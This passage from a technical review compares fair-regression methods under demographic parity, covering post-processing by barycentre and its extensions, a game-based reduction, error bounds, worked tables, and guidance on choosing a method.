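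A program estimates the ranks and the groups' score distributions from a sample of people. It needs their features and group labels but not their outcomes, so a modeller can use applicants whose results are still unknown. The program sorts the scores once, and each later prediction is a quick lookup. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, for any base model and any data, the expected largest gap between two groups is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of people sampled from the smaller group. The bound is 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000. These margins are about as loose as the reduction's, but they do not grow with the complexity of the model, because the correction learns only how the scores are distributed.

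The formula assumes that no noticeable part of a group shares the same score. Tree-based models often break this assumption, so the program adds a tiny random number, for example up to 0.00001, to every score. Even noise this small can change the final scores a lot. If everyone in a group has the same score, the noise alone decides their ranks and spreads their final scores over the whole range of fair scores. The corrected predictor can therefore be as random as the game's mixtures.

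### The correction against the reduction

Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 reduction on five data sets, using random forests of 1,000 trees for both. They ran the reduction from a prototype its authors had shared. The table gives test averages over 30 random splits. The gap is the largest difference between the two groups' shares at any threshold.

| Data set | Squared error: plain forest / reduction / barycentre | Gap: plain forest / reduction / barycentre |
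|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020 / 0.029 / 0.033 | 0.45 / 0.13 / 0.08 |
| Law School | 0.046 / 0.050 / 0.064 | 0.11 / 0.04 / 0.02 |
| US youth survey, grade averages | 0.055 / 0.065 / 0.070 | 0.55 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Portuguese school students, final grades | 3.59 / 3.87 / 4.18 | 0.45 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| One university's students, first-semester grades | 1.31 / 1.40 / 1.49 | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

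On all five data sets, the reduction was more accurate and the barycentre method had the smaller gap. On average, the barycentre method's error was about 12% higher and its gap about 53% smaller. This doesn't show that either method is better, because the table has only one setting of each. A tighter slack would presumably have given the reduction a smaller gap and a higher error. Only a comparison of whole frontiers could show which method loses less accuracy at the same gap.

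The smallest gaps also look suspicious. The Portuguese data cover 649 students, so each test set has about 195. At that size, even a perfectly fair predictor with continuous scores would show an average gap of at least 0.12 by chance. The smallest reported gaps for both methods are below that, which is hard to explain if they were measured on students the methods had not seen.

Fukuchi (2025) proved in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* that, under certain conditions, training first and correcting later does not waste information that a joint method could use. The result concerns minimax optimality. An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other has a lower worst-case error over a given set of possible data distributions. Fukuchi measures error as the squared distance from the best fair predictor and splits it into the error of ordinary regression,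 which no fair algorithm can avoid, and the error from estimating the curves that map each group's scores to the common ones.

Each of these curves has a single input, the score, while the regression may have hundreds, so ordinary regression is usually the harder task, especially with images, text or audio. When its error is larger than the error from estimating the curves, correcting the predictions of an optimal ordinary method is optimal up to a constant factor.

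The theorem covers squared error when the group label is available. It assumes that the curves are neither too flat nor too steep and that the modeller doesn't know in advance how the groups differ. A modeller who knew, for example, that two groups differ only by a constant might do better. The algorithms being compared are required to reach exact parity only in the limit of infinite data. Fukuchi also acknowledges that the optimisation over the curves may be hard to compute.

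### Which of the game's advantages remain?

The reduction works with any loss that meets its Lipschitz condition, while the barycentre formula applies only to squared error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since extended post-processing to many other losses. Its method trains an ordinary model for each group and replaces each person's score with their rank within the group. It then fits one non-decreasing curve from rank to outcome, using the modeller's chosen loss. Ranks have the same distribution in every group, so any such curve satisfies SP, and the second step needs no fairness constraint.

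The choice of loss can change how much each group's scores move. In the example with three scores, the best fair scores under absolute error are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, the same as group 1's original scores. This is because the best compromise at each rank is now a weighted median, and group 1 has 80% of the weight. Group 1's scores therefore don't change, while group 2's rise by 0.20 on average. Noise in the outcomes would make this less extreme, because the median would then be taken over the spread of outcomes in both groups.

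Feng and colleagues also cover Poisson regression for counts, which have no upper limit and so fall outside the reduction's theory, which assumes bounded losses. In tests on Communities and Crime, they predicted quantiles of the crime rate and achieved a lower loss than an earlier fair method, with a small gap. They did not test the reduction. Their method enforces only exact parity and needs the group label.

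Correcting predictions after training now also allows adjustable slack. In *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) let the share of people scoring above any threshold differ between groups by up to a chosen amount. They sort the scores into bins and solve one linear program to find the way of moving people between bins that changes the scores least. With 40 bins and two groups, the program has a few thousand variables. To try another slack, a modeller solves it again without retraining the model, whereas the reduction needs a new series of training runs. They prove that, for squared error, correcting the best unconstrained predictor in this way gives the best predictor within the slack. The correction can be random, because the program may move only some of the people in a bin.

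The method can also protect privacy. It uses the sample only to count how many people from each group fall into each bin, so adding random noise to these counts hides any individual's record. In tests, the noise had little effect unless the privacy requirement was very strict or the bins were very narrow. These tests corrected the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so they measured the effect of the correction alone, not the performance of a complete system.

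Most of these post-processing methods need the group label for every new person. Zhao (2021) notes in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* that rules often prohibit using sensitive data directly in an algorithm. The game can enforce parity without using the label as a feature. Post-processing can too, but it needs a second model to predict group membership, as in the 2024 method of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan. Xian and colleagues sketch a similar extension and warn that fairness then depends on the second model's accuracy. Hiding the label never makes the best fair predictor more accurate, because a modeller who has the label can ignore it.

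The reduction has a clearer advantage when the predictor must come from a particular family. A corrected linear model is no longer linear, since each group's scores pass through a different curve. The optimality results also concern the best predictor of any kind, so correcting the most accurate member of a small family may not give the best result. The correction preserves that member's ranking within each group, and another member might rank a small group better. The reduction searches the family with the constraint in place, but it returns a random mix of predictors, and averaging their predictions can violate SP.

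A restricted model family can also limit the game. A linear model that includes the group label can shift one group's scores by a constant but can't stretch them. In the example, raising group 2's scores by 0.20 gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, which still differ from group 1's 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. To reach parity, a linear model might have to ignore useful features, whereas the barycentre method maps one set of scores to the other.

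None of these corrections handles bounded group loss (BGL). When the model is very flexible and can use the group label, BGL needs no correction, because the most accurate predictor minimises every group's loss at once. If that predictor exceeds a group's loss cap, no other predictor using the same features can meet it. Caps force a trade-off between groups only when the model family is restricted or the group label is missing. The choice of model then matters, and the game remains the natural method.

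### What parity costs when outcomes differ

The objection that full parity asks too much of regression has a precise form. Under SP, the average prediction $m$ is the same in both groups. If the average outcomes are $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_2$, the average absolute error in group $a$ is at least $|m-\bar Y_a|$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{error}_1+\mathrm{error}_2\ \ge\ |\bar Y_1-\bar Y_2|.$$

This is the simplest case of a theorem by Zhao, which uses the Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcomes instead of the difference in their averages. The theorem holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, even when the features predict the outcomes perfectly.

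In the example, the average outcomes are 0.633 and 0.433, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.20. The barycentre scores have errors of 0.04 and 0.16, and the scores that minimise absolute error have errors of 0 and 0.20, so both reach the minimum total.

Zhao warns that overall error can hide this division, because a large error in a small group barely changes the average. Zhao proposes giving both groups equal weight. With equal weights, the barycentre formula gives fair scores of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75, and each group has an average absolute error of 0.10. The overall loss, half the squared error, rises from 0.0037 to 0.0058 because the larger group's scores now change more.

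For squared error, the formula also gives the minimum increase in overall error that exact parity requires. With two groups, it is at least

$$p_1p_2\,(\bar Y_1-\bar Y_2)^2.$$

In the version of Communities and Crime that Chzhen and colleagues used, 970 communities have an average crime rate of 0.35 and the other 1,024 an average of 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact parity must therefore add at least 0.012 to the squared error of the best predictor. The barycentre method added 0.013 to the forest's error. The comparison is rough because a forest is not the best possible predictor, but it suggests that nearly all of the increase came from requiring parity rather than from a weakness of the method. The reduction added only 0.009, less than exact parity would require, and it left a larger gap between the groups.

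Loosening the fairness constraint helps, but not always much. If each group may differ from the population by up to 0.05 at every threshold, two groups can differ from each other by at most 0.10, so their average predictions can also differ by at most 0.10. For the same crime data, the two groups' absolute errors must still add up to at least 0.12.

Making predictions fairer adds little error when outcomes differ little between groups. On the Law School dataset, Zhao trained a neural network to build internal features that look similar in both groups. The gap between the groups fell from 0.30 to 0.05, while the squared error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035.

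The bound also treats every departure from the recorded outcomes as an error. Chzhen and colleagues give the example of salaries, where the most accurate model predicts what the market pays, including any effect of discrimination. Someone who sets fair salaries wants to depart from that prediction. The objection is therefore strongest where the outcome measures something real that the decision depends on, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack.

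### Parity only where it matters

Several proposals from 2026 still aim for parity but require it in only part of the score range, or allow a limited distance between the groups. The next table applies them to the example with three scores. The added loss is again half the squared error.

| Requirement | Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0 |
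| Equal shares at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.0003 |
| Equal shares at every cut-off from 0.7 up | 0.40, 0.60, 0.84 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.84 | 0.0024 |
| Average distance of at most 0.10 | 0.38, 0.58, 0.88 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.68 | 0.0008 |
| Largest distance of at most 0.10 | 0.40, 0.58, 0.86 | 0.30, 0.48, 0.76 | 0.0013 |
| Full parity | 0.38, 0.56, 0.84 | 0.38, 0.56, 0.84 | 0.0037 |

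Parity at a single cut-off adds less than a tenth as much error as full parity, because only the predictions for the middle third of group 2 have to change. Charpentier and colleagues compute such corrections using one multiplier for each group and chosen threshold, similar to the multipliers in the game. However, they find the multipliers by solving a single convex problem on unlabelled data, and they never retrain the base model. Their method moves people's scores just far enough to cross a threshold, so scores bunch there. They warn that this can create odd incentives near a cut-off, and that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere. They recommend publishing the chosen thresholds and testing alternatives.

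*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* enforces parity at every cut-off above a chosen level. A hospital might need parity only among patients whose predicted risk is high enough for intensive monitoring, and a housing agency only among applicants near the top of the list. The modeller also fixes the share of each group that may exceed the level, which is one third in the table. Within that top share, the method averages the groups' scores as the barycentre does. Everyone else keeps their own score unless it is above the level. Restricting parity to the tail preserves little accuracy if the groups differ most there, as they do in the table, where the accuracy loss is still about two thirds of the loss under full parity.

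Wang and colleagues instead limit the Wasserstein distance between the groups. For two groups and squared error, their solution keeps the weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank and changes only the difference between them. In the example, these differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. To limit the average distance, the method subtracts the same amount from every difference and sets any negative results to zero. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0, 0.10 and 0.20. To limit the largest distance, it cuts every difference to at most 0.10. To limit the root-mean-square distance, it shrinks all three differences by the same factor.

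A small distance can leave a large gap in shares, as with the earlier scores of 0.55 and 0.70. In every row of the table except full parity, some cut-off leaves the groups' shares a third apart, as far as with no correction. A distance limit is therefore better suited to salaries or insurance premiums, where the size of the score matters directly, than to admissions with a cut-off.

All three proposals need the group label at prediction time, but the game does not. The game can also limit parity to the upper tail by dropping the constraints at lower thresholds. On a grid of 40 thresholds, keeping only the 9 at or above 0.8 reduces the number of multipliers for two groups from 160 to 36. The limit on the number of rounds falls by only 29%, so the benefit is mainly in accuracy.

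The game could also limit the average distance between two groups. For scores on a grid, that distance equals the absolute gap averaged over all thresholds. The opponent would penalize the total of the gaps instead of each gap separately.

### Choosing a method

Post-processing should be the default for SP when the group label is available. It takes one training run, works with a model that is already in use, and can use data on people whose outcomes are unknown. With squared error, a modeller can also vary the slack without retraining. Post-processing is less reliable for a very small group, because 100 people give only a rough estimate of the group's score distribution, but the reduction has the same difficulty.

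The game is the better choice for bounded group loss (BGL). It is also better for statistical parity (SP) when the predictor must come from a restricted family, or when the group label is unavailable at prediction time and the features predict it poorly. Then a correction based on guessed group membership may miss its target, while the game measures the gaps using the true group labels in the training data. The game also suits a modeller who needs an adjustable slack with a loss other than squared error, since Feng and colleagues' method requires exact parity and Xian and colleagues' method assumes squared error.

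Even a modeller who plans to use the game for SP can compute the barycentre first, if the training data include group labels. The error it adds estimates the smallest increase in error that a flexible model must accept to reach exact parity. If that increase is too large, the modeller can relax the parity requirement before starting hundreds of training runs.
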